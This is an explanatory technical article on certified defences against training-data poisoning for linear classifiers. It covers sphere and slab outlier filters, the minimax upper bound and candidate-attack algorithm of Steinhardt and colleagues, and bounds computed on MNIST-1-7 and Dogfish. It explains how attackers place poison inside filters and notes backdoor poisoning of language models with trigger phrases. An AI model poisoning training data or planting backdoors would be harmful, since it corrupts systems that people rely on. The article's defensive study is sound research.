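# Certified robustness to training-data poisoning: sphere and slab defences and why their bounds are loose

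## Poisoned training data, linear classifiers and outlier filters

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to damage the model trained on them. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures of computer worms, and lists a 2008 attack on spam filters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that an outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a scraper to collect. An outsider can also send examples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn language from its users, who taught it offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes that case and cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern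 about deploying machine learning.

A common defence against poisoned training data is to discard outliers and train on the remaining examples. For linear classifiers defended this way, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to compute an approximate upper bound on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. It also constructs an attack that gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. The two bounds are close on two image datasets but far apart on two text datasets.

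### The attacker and the defender

Steinhardt and colleagues treat poisoning as a game between two players, a framing they take from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*. It runs as follows:

1. The clean training set D_c consists of n labelled examples, drawn at random from the distribution p* that the classifier will also face in use.
2. The attacker studies D_c and adds a poisoned set D_p of εn examples.
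3. The defender trains on the two sets together, obtains a model θ̂, and suffers the test loss L(θ̂), the average loss on fresh examples from p*.

The attacker wants to raise L(θ̂), which the defender wants to keep low. ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 1,000 clean examples and ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 300 poisoned examples, which make up about 23% of the 1,300 the defender receives.

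This attacker knows the whole clean training set and the defender's algorithm. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes the attacker knows the test set as well. Few real attackers know this much. The usual justification is that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since a determined attacker can often work out the details of a system, and Barreno and colleagues prefer to err by overestimating the attacker. An informed attacker can also use any poisoned set that an ignorant one might stumble on, so a limit that holds against the informed attacker holds against the ignorant one too.

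The game covers only attackers who insert examples, not those who alter existing ones, although NIST counts both as data poisoning. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that insertion is the realistic case because product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims regularly come from strangers, whereas changing a stored record requires breaking into the system first. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) studies the other case, in which the attacker shifts a limited number of existing examples by a bounded amount or replaces them outright. A limit for one game does not carry over to the other, because replacement also removes good examples that insertion leaves in place.

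Damage here means the average loss over ordinary test data. In the terms of Barreno and colleagues, the attack is therefore causative (it works through training), indiscriminate (it targets no particular input) and an attack on availability (it stops the system from doing its normal job). One of their examples is a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from everyday correspondence, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail.

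A targeted attack would instead make the filter block one chosen message. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that such attacks are harder to detect because they cause no significant drop in overall performance. A limit on average loss gives almost no protection against them, because one wrong answer among 10,000 test messages changes the error rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of attack are serious, and choose to study overall damage because it compromises the model broadly and interferes with basic statistical properties of learning. Attacks that cause overall damage, known as availability attacks, are also easier to notice, since NIST points out that they usually show up in routine accuracy figures. Even so, a defender would rather prevent the damage than discover it after training.

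Recent work on language models departs further from this game. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls a fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the training set, and wants to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. Neither ε nor average test loss is the natural measure in this setting.

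### The classifier and its loss

A linear classifier takes each example as a vector x of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and multiplies each number by its corresponding weight in a vector θ. It predicts the label +1 if the weighted sum θᵀx is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface, which is a line when d = 2.

If y is the true label, the product y·θᵀx is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger the further the example lies from the boundary. Counting errors directly is awkward for training, because the count jumps as θ changes. A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss instead:

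ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx)

An example with margin 2 has a hinge loss of 0, one with margin 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the prediction is right, and one with margin −3 has a loss of 4. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. A guarantee that the average test hinge loss stays under 0.1 therefore also guarantees an error rate under 10%.

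The hinge loss is convex in θ, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This matters more than usual under attack. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their upper bounds would not be valid for a non-convex loss, because an attacker could try to steer the optimiser into a bad local minimum.

Training usually includes regularisation, a charge for large weights. In the version that Koh and colleagues use, the defender minimises

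(λ/2)·‖θ‖² + the average hinge loss on the training examples,

where λ sets the size of the charge. Steinhardt and colleagues simply cap the length of θ at a radius ρ. Either way the aim is to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training sample, so that its loss on clean training data stays close to its loss on new data. Regularisation also looks like a cheap protection against poison, since it reduces the pull of any single example. Koh and colleagues found that more of it can make matters worse: the model becomes less able to accommodate the few poisoned points while still fitting everything else.

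Outlier filters are needed because a single poisoned example can, in some cases, change an unprotected model arbitrarily. Suppose examples have two features, with positives clustered around (2, 0) and negatives around (−2, 0). The weights θ = (0.5, 0) give both cluster centres a margin of exactly 1 and a loss of zero. An attacker then adds a point at (−100, 0) with the label +1. Its margin is −50 and its loss is 51, which equals the combined loss of 510 ordinary examples at 0.1 each. The attacker could have placed it even farther away, at (−1,000, 0), for a larger loss. Training minimises the total loss, so it shifts the model towards fitting the poisoned point.

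The defender therefore fixes a feasible set F of acceptable labelled points and trains only on the examples inside it:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F

The filter removes any poison outside F, so a competent attacker places every point inside. It also removes clean examples that are unusual enough to fall outside F. A tighter filter restricts the attacker more but discards more clean data. Koh and colleagues set their thresholds to drop 5% of each class, while Steinhardt and colleagues mention 30% as an example.

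### The sphere and the slab

Both filters start from the class centroids, the average positive example μ₊ and the average negative example μ₋. For a point with label y, write μ_y for the centroid of the class that the label names and μ_−y for the centroid of the other class. The sphere defence keeps a point if it lies within a radius r_y of its own centroid:

F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y}

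Later papers, beginning with Koh and colleagues, call this the L2 defence. The slab defence ignores every direction except the one that joins the two centroids:

F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y}

The inner product ⟨·,·⟩ is the displacement of x from its class centroid along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. Dividing the threshold s_y by that distance converts it to an ordinary distance. The filter keeps every point between two parallel planes, one on each side of the class centroid, however far the point lies in other directions. According to Koh and colleagues, the idea is to look for outliers only in the direction that matters for telling the classes apart, whereas the sphere treats all directions alike.

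In the example with centroids (2, 0) and (−2, 0), let the sphere radius be 1.5 and the slab threshold 4. The centroids are 4 apart, so the slab allows a positive point to lie up to 1 from its centroid along the horizontal axis. The results for four points that an attacker might submit with the label +1 are as follows.

| Point | Distance from (2, 0) | Sphere, limit 1.5 | Slab score | Slab, limit 4 |
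|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1) | 1.28 | passes | 3.2 | passes |
| (0.7, 0) | 1.30 | passes | 5.2 | fails |
| (2, 5) | 5 | fails | 0 | passes |
| (−2, 0) | 4 | fails | 16 | fails |

The first two points are almost equally far from the positive centroid. Of these, the slab rejects only (0.7, 0), because that point is displaced directly towards the negative class. The third is displaced at right angles to the line between the centroids, and the slab does not measure displacement in that direction. The last is a typical negative example mislabelled as positive, and it fails both tests because each filter compares a point with the centroid of its labelled class.

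A defender who applies both filters keeps only points in the overlap of the two regions, here a disc with its left and right ends cut off. For the weights θ = (0.5, 0), the worst positive point under the sphere alone is (0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.75. Adding the slab forces the horizontal coordinate to be at least 1, so the loss is at most 0.5. If the model relies on the vertical feature instead, the slab doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, and only the sphere limits it. With d features, the slab restricts one direction, and only the sphere restricts the other d − 1.

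### Where the centroids come from

The formulas assume known centroids μ₊ and μ₋. In a fixed filter, the poisoned data do not affect F. One example is a rule that admits only documents written with an approved list of words. Another is the oracle filter, which uses the true centroids of p*. No defender could build an oracle filter, since the true distribution is what the defender is trying to learn about, but it is useful as a test. If attacks succeed even against an oracle, a practical filter of the same type offers little assurance. A practical filter may still fail even if the oracle version holds up.

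A defender with some trustworthy data can get closer to the ideal. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot corrupt, and computes the filtering rule from that alone. The filter is then fixed, and its centroids are estimates that the attacker cannot influence. Without such data, the defender has to use a data-dependent filter and estimate the centroids from clean and poisoned data together, which lets the attacker shift the feasible set as well as place points in it.

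### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a filter against known attacks does not show that it will stop new ones, because the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past the filters they studied. They then designed attacks with the filters built in as constraints, and these raised the test error on a corpus of spam email about eightfold. In regression, where the model predicts a number, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that attacks built to avoid detection also got through existing defences, and that some defended models did worse than an unprotected one.

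*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes certified robustness as a proof that the worst-case impact of any poisoning strategy stays below some bound. In the game above, the worst case is the largest L(θ̂) that any choice of D_p can produce for a given dataset, filter and ε. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but it can be bounded from above and below. An upper bound of 0.10 means that no permitted attack can cause a loss above 0.10. A lower bound comes from constructing an actual poisoned set and training on it. If the resulting loss is 0.09, the worst case is at least 0.09. Together, these bounds place the worst case between 0.09 and 0.10.

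Suppose instead that the upper bound is 1.0 and the best known attack reaches 0.3. The worst case might be 0.3, which would make the bound very pessimistic, or it might be close to 1.0, which would mean that much stronger attacks exist. We therefore can't infer that a classifier is vulnerable from a high upper bound, or that it is safe from a weak attack. Sosnin and colleagues use two terms from software verification to describe methods that give guarantees. A method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it also certifies every case that is safe. Methods that overestimate what the attacker can do are sound but incomplete, so their guarantees are true but can be too weak to use. Solving for the exact worst case is both sound and complete, but so far it takes too much computation for all but small models.

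In much of the recent literature, "certificate" means the number of training examples an attacker would have to change before a prediction could change. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses certificates of this kind. They apply to individual predictions, whereas the 2017 certificate bounds the average loss for a fixed amount of poison.

That earlier certificate is approximate, because it assumes that training and test loss on clean data are close and that filtering out a few clean examples barely changes the model. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack has only mixed with poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for the design stage. A designer can run it on datasets known to be clean to learn how well a type of filter holds up, then deploy the filter elsewhere with more confidence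 but no guarantee.

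## How the worst-case bound is derived

The worst-case test loss is hard to compute because it is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses D_p to maximise the test loss, but D_p affects that loss only through θ̂, which minimises the training loss on the filtered data. The attacker therefore has to retrain the model to find out how moving a single poisoned point changes the test loss. Koh and colleagues note that bilevel problems are in general non-convex and intractable to solve exactly. Approximate methods can still find harmful poisoned sets, but they give no upper bound on the worst-case loss.

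Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with a training loss, so that the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. A game over a single function is much easier to solve, but the replacement relies on two assumptions and one inequality.

### From test loss to the minimax loss

Write L(θ; D) for the total loss of a model θ on a dataset D, so that (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) is its average loss on the n clean training examples. L(θ), with no dataset, remains the expected loss on fresh examples. The derivation goes through three steps:

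(i) L(θ̂) ≈ (1/n)·L(θ̂; D_c)

(ii) (1/n)·L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ (1/n)·L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

(iii) (1/n)·L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F)) ≈ (1/n)·L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

Approximation (i) replaces fresh examples with the clean training examples, D_c. For a model chosen in advance, this would introduce only ordinary sampling error. But the attacker sees D_c before choosing the poison, and could try to steer training towards a model that does well on D_c and badly on fresh examples. A guarantee therefore has to cover every model the defender might end up with, not just one fixed model.

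Statistical learning theory supplies such guarantees under the name of uniform convergence. The one that Steinhardt and colleagues use comes from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. Suppose that no example vector is longer than R and that the defender considers only weight vectors of length at most ρ. Then for the hinge loss, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data, every such θ satisfies

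L(θ) ≤ (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + ρR·(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

The inequality holds for all permitted θ at once, so it holds for whichever θ the attack produces. An attack that makes the test loss high must therefore also make the loss on the clean training data high.

With 10,000 clean examples, δ = 0.05 and ρR = 1, the added term is about 0.032. With ρR = 10 it is about 0.32, more than three times a certificate of 0.1. A defender therefore wants a small ρ, but not too small, because no margin can exceed ρR. If ρR is 0.5, every example has a hinge loss of at least 0.5, even under the best model. The formula does not include the number of features d, which helps with text, where there can be more distinct words than documents. But d can still affect the term indirectly, since vectors with more non-zero entries tend to be longer and so raise R.

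Inequality (ii) adds the losses of the poisoned points that survive the filter to the sum. The hinge loss is never negative, so adding them cannot lower the total, and the inequality holds for any model and any poison. The worse the model fits the poisoned points, the more the inequality overstates the damage. The new sum can have up to (1 + ε)n terms but is still divided by n, so the result can be up to 1 + ε times the average loss over those terms. If ε = 0.3 and every point has a loss of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.13. Koh and colleagues give the same inequality with the factor 1 + ε written out.

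Approximation (iii) ignores the filter's effect on clean examples. The real defender trains θ̂ only on points inside F, clean or poisoned. The derivation replaces θ̂ with θ̃, the model trained on all of D_c and the poison that passes the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues expect little difference as long as the filter does not remove important clean points.

This substitution can make the final figure too low but never too high, because θ̃ by definition has the smallest possible loss on D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F), and the loss of θ̂ there may be larger. The error is at most the total loss of θ̂ on the discarded clean points divided by n, because θ̂ does at least as well as θ̃ on the points that the filter keeps. If the filter drops 5% of the clean data and θ̂ has an average loss of 2 on those points, approximation (iii) understates the training loss by at most 0.1.

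Koh and colleagues make the same simplification when they design attacks. They note that it favours the defender, because an attacker might place poison so that the filter discards particularly useful clean examples. This is impossible against a fixed filter, since the poison does not affect F.

After the three steps, the training loss in question belongs to θ̃, which minimises it. The attacker also gains nothing by placing points outside F, because swapping a point that the filter would delete for any feasible one adds a non-negative loss. The worst case is therefore

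M = max over D_p ⊆ F of [ min over θ of (1/n)·L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

The minimax loss M is the highest training loss, summed over clean and poisoned points and divided by n, that the attacker can force on a defender who responds with the best available model. If approximations (i) and (iii) hold, the worst-case test loss is at most about M.

### Letting the attacker choose last

M still involves a search over every possible set of εn points, with a full training run for each. The next step reverses the order of play. In M, the attacker commits to a poisoned set and the defender then picks the best θ for it. Suppose instead that the defender commits to θ first and the attacker picks the worst poison for that θ. Going last is never a disadvantage, so the loss in the reversed game is at least as high:

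M ≤ min over θ of [ max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n)·L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

This holds because, for any model θ′ and any poisoned set, the best model for that set has a loss on it no higher than that of θ′, and θ′ has a loss on that set no higher than on the poisoned set that is worst for θ′. Since this is true of every pair, it is true of the attacker's best set and the defender's best model.

The inner maximum is now easy to simplify. With θ fixed, no retraining takes place, and each poisoned point contributes its own loss regardless of where the others are. If one location in F has the highest loss, the attacker does best to put all εn points there. Dividing εn copies of that loss by n leaves ε times the loss, and so the inner maximum is

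U(θ) = (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

U(θ) is the clean loss plus ε times the largest loss of any feasible point. The argument requires the feasible set F to be fixed. If the filter depends on the data, moving one poisoned point can change which other locations are feasible, so placing all the poisoned points at a single location may no longer be optimal.

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, so the certificate is still valid, though weaker, if the designer stops optimising early. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this form on the error rate, using the model trained on clean data as θ.

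U is also convex in θ for any F. For a fixed example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx) is convex because it is the maximum of a constant and a linear function of θ. The maximum of any collection of convex functions is also convex. F only determines which functions are in the collection, so U is convex whether F is a solid ball, a set of isolated points or the set of all whole-number word counts. A discrete F makes the worst point harder to find, which causes the difficulty with text, but it adds no local minima to U.

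If the defender uses a charge for large weights in place of a hard cap on their length, the function to minimise becomes, in the version of Koh and colleagues,

(λ(1 + ε)/2)·‖θ‖² + (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The first term has a factor of 1 + ε because the losses are divided by n rather than by the total number of training examples. This function is also convex. Its minimum is still an upper bound on the clean loss, but the bound now includes the penalty on the weights.

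### The worst point inside the filters

Computing U(θ) requires finding the feasible point with the highest loss. The hinge loss rises as the margin falls, so this is the point with the smallest y·θᵀx. The search finds this point for each label separately and keeps the one with the higher loss.

For the sphere defence alone there is an exact formula. Write a feasible point as x = μ_y + u, where the displacement u from the centroid has length at most r_y. Its margin is y·θᵀμ_y + y·θᵀu. The last term is smallest when u points directly against y·θ and uses the whole radius, which makes it −r_y‖θ‖. The largest loss for label y is therefore

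max(0, 1 − y·θᵀμ_y + r_y‖θ‖)

and the point that causes it is μ_y − y·r_y·θ/‖θ‖, on the surface of the sphere.

If the centroid is on the correct side of the decision boundary, its distance from the boundary is m = y·θᵀμ_y/‖θ‖. The worst loss is then max(0, 1 − (m − r_y)‖θ‖). If the whole sphere lies on the correct side, m exceeds r_y, and increasing ‖θ‖ without changing θ's direction reduces the worst loss, eventually to zero. If the sphere crosses the boundary, the same change increases the worst loss.

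Adding the slab gives a small quadratic program, the minimisation of a linear function under the sphere and slab constraints, which Steinhardt and colleagues pass to a standard solver. This too can be worked out by hand. Let h be the slab threshold as an ordinary distance, that is, s_y divided by the distance between the centroids. Let a be the component of θ along that line and b the length of the rest of θ. The worst point for the sphere lies r_y|a|/‖θ‖ from the centroid along the line. If that is no more than h, the slab has no effect. Otherwise the attacker goes as far as h along the line and spends the remaining radius at right angles to it, and the worst loss is

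max(0, 1 − y·θᵀμ_y + h|a| + b·√(r_y² − h²))

The earlier example has centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), a sphere radius of 1.5 and a slab that allows a displacement of 1. In this version, half the clean examples sit at each centroid, and the defender's weight vector can have length at most 1. Four possible models give the following values.

| θ | Clean loss | Worst loss, sphere alone | Worst loss, both filters |
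|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model (0.6, 0.8) classifies both centroids correctly, with a margin of 1.2, but its boundary is tilted and passes through the sphere. The worst positive point in the sphere is (1.1, −1.2), which has a margin of −0.3 and a loss of 1.3. This point is 0.9 from the centroid along the horizontal axis, and the slab allows up to 1, so the slab does not exclude it. For this θ, U therefore equals 1.3ε with or without the slab.

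The model (1, 0) does much better. Under both filters, every feasible positive point has a horizontal coordinate of at least 1, and so a margin of at least 1. By symmetry, negative points also have a margin of at least 1. All clean and poisoned losses are therefore zero, so U = 0, and no amount of poison can raise the minimax loss above zero. Under the sphere alone, the worst positive point is (0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.5, so U = 0.5ε. No permitted model improves on this bound. The margin at the centroid is at most 2‖θ‖, so the worst loss is at least 1 − 2‖θ‖ + 1.5‖θ‖ = 1 − 0.5‖θ‖, which is at least 0.5 when ‖θ‖ is at most 1.

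With ε = 0.3, the certificate is 0.15 for the sphere alone and 0 for the sphere and slab together. Evaluating U only at the poorly chosen θ = (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.39 in both cases, so the slab would appear to have no benefit.

The certificate also depends on ρ, the cap on the length of the weight vector. If the defender doubled ρ from 1 to 2, the model (2, 0) would lower the sphere-only certificate to zero. But the added term in the uniform-convergence bound would also double, so the guarantee on test loss would improve by less than the certificate.

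### The algorithm

In a real dataset, nobody can read the best θ off a table, so Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an algorithm from online learning, the study of procedures that repeatedly make a decision and then see its loss. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, stresses that the losses need not come from a fixed distribution and may even be adversarial, which suits a game against an attacker.

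The algorithm starts with θ_0 = 0, a running total z_0 = 0, a scale κ_0 = 1/η for some step size η, and U* set to infinity. It then runs for εn rounds, one for each poisoned example in the attacker's budget. Round t goes as follows:

1. Find the feasible point (x_t, y_t) with the highest loss under the current model θ_{t−1}, and add it to the candidate attack.
2. Compute U(θ_{t−1}), which takes little extra work now that the worst point is known. If it is below U*, it becomes the new U*.
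3. Compute the gradient g_t = (1/n)·∇L(θ_{t−1}; D_c) + ε·∇ℓ(θ_{t−1}; x_t, y_t), the direction in which U rises fastest.
4. Set z_t = z_{t−1} − g_t and κ_t = max(κ_{t−1}, ‖z_t‖/ρ). The next model is θ_t = z_t/κ_t.

For the hinge loss, an example contributes −y·x to the gradient if its margin is below 1 and nothing if its margin is above 1. The update therefore moves the model towards fitting the latest attack point and the clean examples whose margins are below 1. Dividing z_t by κ_t, which is at least ‖z_t‖/ρ, keeps the weight vector no longer than the permitted length ρ.

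The algorithm outputs U*, the lowest upper bound it found, and a candidate attack consisting of the εn points. Training a model on the clean data plus those points gives a lower bound on M, because M is the maximum over all feasible poisoned sets and this is one of them.

In the example with the sphere alone, let ε = 0.3, η = 1 and ρ = 1. At θ_0 = (0, 0) every point has a loss of 1, so U = 1.3 and all feasible points tie for worst. Suppose the solver returns (0.5, 0) with the label +1. The clean examples have a margin of 0 and contribute (−2, 0) to the gradient on average, and the attack point contributes 0.3 × (−0.5, 0), so g_1 = (−2.15, 0) and z_1 = (2.15, 0). The scale rises from 1 to 2.15, and the new model is (1, 0), for which U = 0.15. The clean points now have a margin of 2 and contribute nothing to the gradient. If the solver keeps returning (0.5, 0), each round adds 0.15 to both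 z and κ, and the model does not change.

The candidate attack consists of 0.3n copies of (0.5, 0) labelled +1. The best response to it within the cap is (1, 0), with a training loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The upper and lower bounds on M are both 0.15, so M is exactly 0.15. All of that loss comes from the poisoned points, and (1, 0) still classifies every clean example correctly.

Early rounds can produce poor attack points because these points exploit a model that no sensible defender would use. In a later version of the attack, Koh and colleagues add a burn-in period, during which the model updates as usual but the algorithm does not save the points it finds.

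### Why the upper and lower bounds meet

In the example, the two bounds are equal after two rounds. Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the gap between them in general. It uses a measure from online learning called regret, which is a procedure's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight.

Let f_t be the loss function that the defender faces in round t, with the attack point of that round carrying the full weight ε:

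f_t(θ) = (1/n)·L(θ; D_c) + ε·ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)

The defender incurs f_t(θ_{t−1}), because θ_{t−1} is the model in place when the attacker picks the point. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_{t−1}) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ)

The algorithm chooses the attack point (x_t, y_t) to be the worst feasible point for θ_{t−1}, so f_t(θ_{t−1}) equals U(θ_{t−1}). The first sum is therefore the sum of the upper bounds the algorithm computed.

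For the second sum, set T = εn and divide by T. The clean term is the same in every round, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The poisoned term becomes (ε/T)·Σ ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t), and ε/T = 1/n. The average of the f_t is therefore

(1/n)·L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

where D_p is the set of all the attack points found. Its minimum over θ is the training loss that the candidate attack causes. Call this loss A. Dividing the definition of regret by εn now gives

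Regret(εn)/(εn) = (average of U(θ_{t−1}) over the rounds) − A

U* is the smallest of the values in that average and so cannot exceed it. It follows that

A ≤ M ≤ U* and U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn)

By Proposition 1, if the average regret is small, the certificate is close to the minimax loss and the candidate attack is close to the best attack. The argument also applies beyond poisoning. Orabona's textbook shows how to use online algorithms to solve this kind of minimax problem, including the case where one player always gives the best response, as the attacker does here.

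In the example, the defender's loss in the first round is 1.3, compared with 0.15 for the best fixed model. The defender adds no regret after that, so total regret is 1.15 however long the algorithm runs. With 1,000 clean examples there are 300 rounds, and Proposition 1 guarantees a gap of at most 1.15/300, or about 0.004. The actual gap is zero because U* is the best value over all rounds, so the poor first round does not affect it.

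For the algorithm in general, Steinhardt and colleagues state the bound

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖g_t‖²/(2κ_t)

If no gradient is longer than G, the sum is at most ηTG²/2, because κ_t is at least 1/η. Choosing η = ρ/(G√T) balances the two terms and makes the average regret at most ρG/√T. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on the gap. Convergence is often faster. If the cap on the weights keeps binding, κ_t grows in proportion to t, as it does in the example, and the average regret falls as log(T)/T.

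For a fixed ε, the number of rounds grows with the amount of clean data, so the guaranteed gap shrinks toward zero. It can be wide when there is little poison. For example, suppose that ρ = 1 and no clean or feasible point has norm greater than 1, so that G is at most 1 + ε. With 10,000 clean examples and ε = 0.3, there are 3,000 rounds and the gap is at most 0.024. With ε = 0.003, there are only 30 rounds and the gap is at most 0.18. Running the algorithm longer tightens the guarantee, but the proof then requires each attack point to count as a fraction of an example, so the result is not directly a poisoned set that an attacker could submit.

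The certificate does not depend on these rates, because the inequalities A ≤ M ≤ U* hold whatever the regret is. Existing regret bounds for this family of algorithms did not apply, since κ_t adapts as the algorithm runs, and Steinhardt and colleagues give their own without a full proof. A designer can instead compute A and U* and check the difference. A small difference shows that U* is close to M, but whether M is close to the worst-case test loss depends on steps (i) to (iii).

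### What the certificate requires

The regret bound requires a convex loss, and so does the definition of M, which assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest training loss. For a non-convex loss, U(θ) would still be a valid limit on the lowest achievable training loss, but not on the loss of a defender stuck in a bad local minimum. Logistic regression and the support vector machine both have convex losses. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the framework to extend to classification with more than two classes.

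The inner maximisation must be solvable, and an approximate answer is safe only if it does not underestimate the maximum. Suppose the true worst loss is 1.3 but a heuristic search finds a point with a loss of only 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the reported U is 0.15 too low, and the certificate may be false. Enlarging the feasible set to make the problem easier cannot lower the maximum, so the certificate stays valid but may be loose. The text experiments require this compromise.

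For classifiers whose loss depends only on the margin, the task is to maximise a linear function over F. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that this is often possible even for discrete sets, for instance by dynamic programming, and suggest that filters based on a language model or on the covariance of the clean data might be handled the same way. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the framework can include a filter that removes points with a high training loss. Such a filter depends on a model trained on the poisoned data, so F would not be fixed.

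The algorithm needs clean data to compute the first term of U and most of the gradient, and also to estimate the centroids if the designer wants to imitate an oracle filter. If the data already contained poison, the algorithm would treat that poison as clean. The result would bound the effect of a further εn points on the loss over the contaminated set, but not the loss on genuine examples. A designer can therefore use the certificate to assess a defence at the design stage, but not to guarantee the robustness of a deployed model.

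## Computed bounds for image data with a fixed filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first ran the algorithm on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. The defender trains a linear support vector machine on the data that passes an oracle filter, which combines the sphere and slab defences. Because poisoned data cannot change this filter and the hinge loss is convex, the derivation of U* and Proposition 1 apply unchanged.

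### The datasets and the computation

MNIST-1-7 contains the 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 brightness values. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish and comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Koh and Liang passed each photograph through Inception v3, a neural network already trained to recognise objects, and retrained only its top layer. The 2,048 inputs to that layer are the features. The test-set sizes and clean error rates below come from Koh and colleagues, who used the same datasets a year later.

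| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 13,007 | 1,800 |
| Test images | 2,163 | 600 |
| Features | 784 | 2,048 |
| Test error without poison | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned points at ε = 0.3 | 3,902 | 540 |

In every round, the algorithm solves a quadratic program for each label y to find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model θ:

minimise y·θᵀx

subject to ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

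At ε = 0.3 this means 7,804 programs for MNIST-1-7 and 1,080 for Dogfish.

The objective is linear and both constraints are convex, so the solver finds the global worst point and U is not understated. The number of features makes little difference to the difficulty. Only movement along θ changes the margin, and only movement along the line between the centroids counts towards the slab constraint. Movement at right angles to both uses up some of the sphere's radius without helping the attacker. The worst point therefore lies in the plane through the class centroid spanned by these two directions, whether the data have 784 features or 2,048.

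The results depend on the filter thresholds and on ρ, the cap on the length of the weight vector. In a figure illustrating the two filters, Steinhardt and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so that each filter alone would discard about 30% of it. A reviewer of their paper complained that it did not report the thresholds, ρ or the step size used in the experiments. A looser filter would enlarge F and could raise the bounds, so the bounds apply to one configuration of the defence rather than to the datasets themselves.

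### The bounds and the measured error

With 30% poison, the upper bound U* is 0.07 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.10 for Dogfish. On both datasets, the candidate attack causes a training loss almost equal to U*. The minimax loss M lies between these two values, so the computation determines M almost exactly.

In the conference version of their paper, Steinhardt and colleagues describe the bounds as 7% and 10% on test error. However, the algorithm computes a bound on hinge loss. This also limits the error rate, but the limit may be loose because correct predictions with small margins add to the loss too.

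Measured test error was at most 4% on both datasets for every attack tested and every ε up to 0.3. On MNIST-1-7, 4% is about 86 of the 2,163 test images, compared with about 15 errors for a classifier trained on clean data and about 151 allowed by the bound. The corresponding numbers for Dogfish are 24, 8 and 60 out of 600. Another attack might cause more errors, since the candidate attack maximises training loss rather than the number of mistakes. But if the approximations behind the certificate hold, no attack can push the error above 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish.

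The reviewer also warned that a failed attack does not show that a model is robust. That objection would be fair if the 4% figure were the only evidence, but the upper bounds for this particular game also cover untried attacks.

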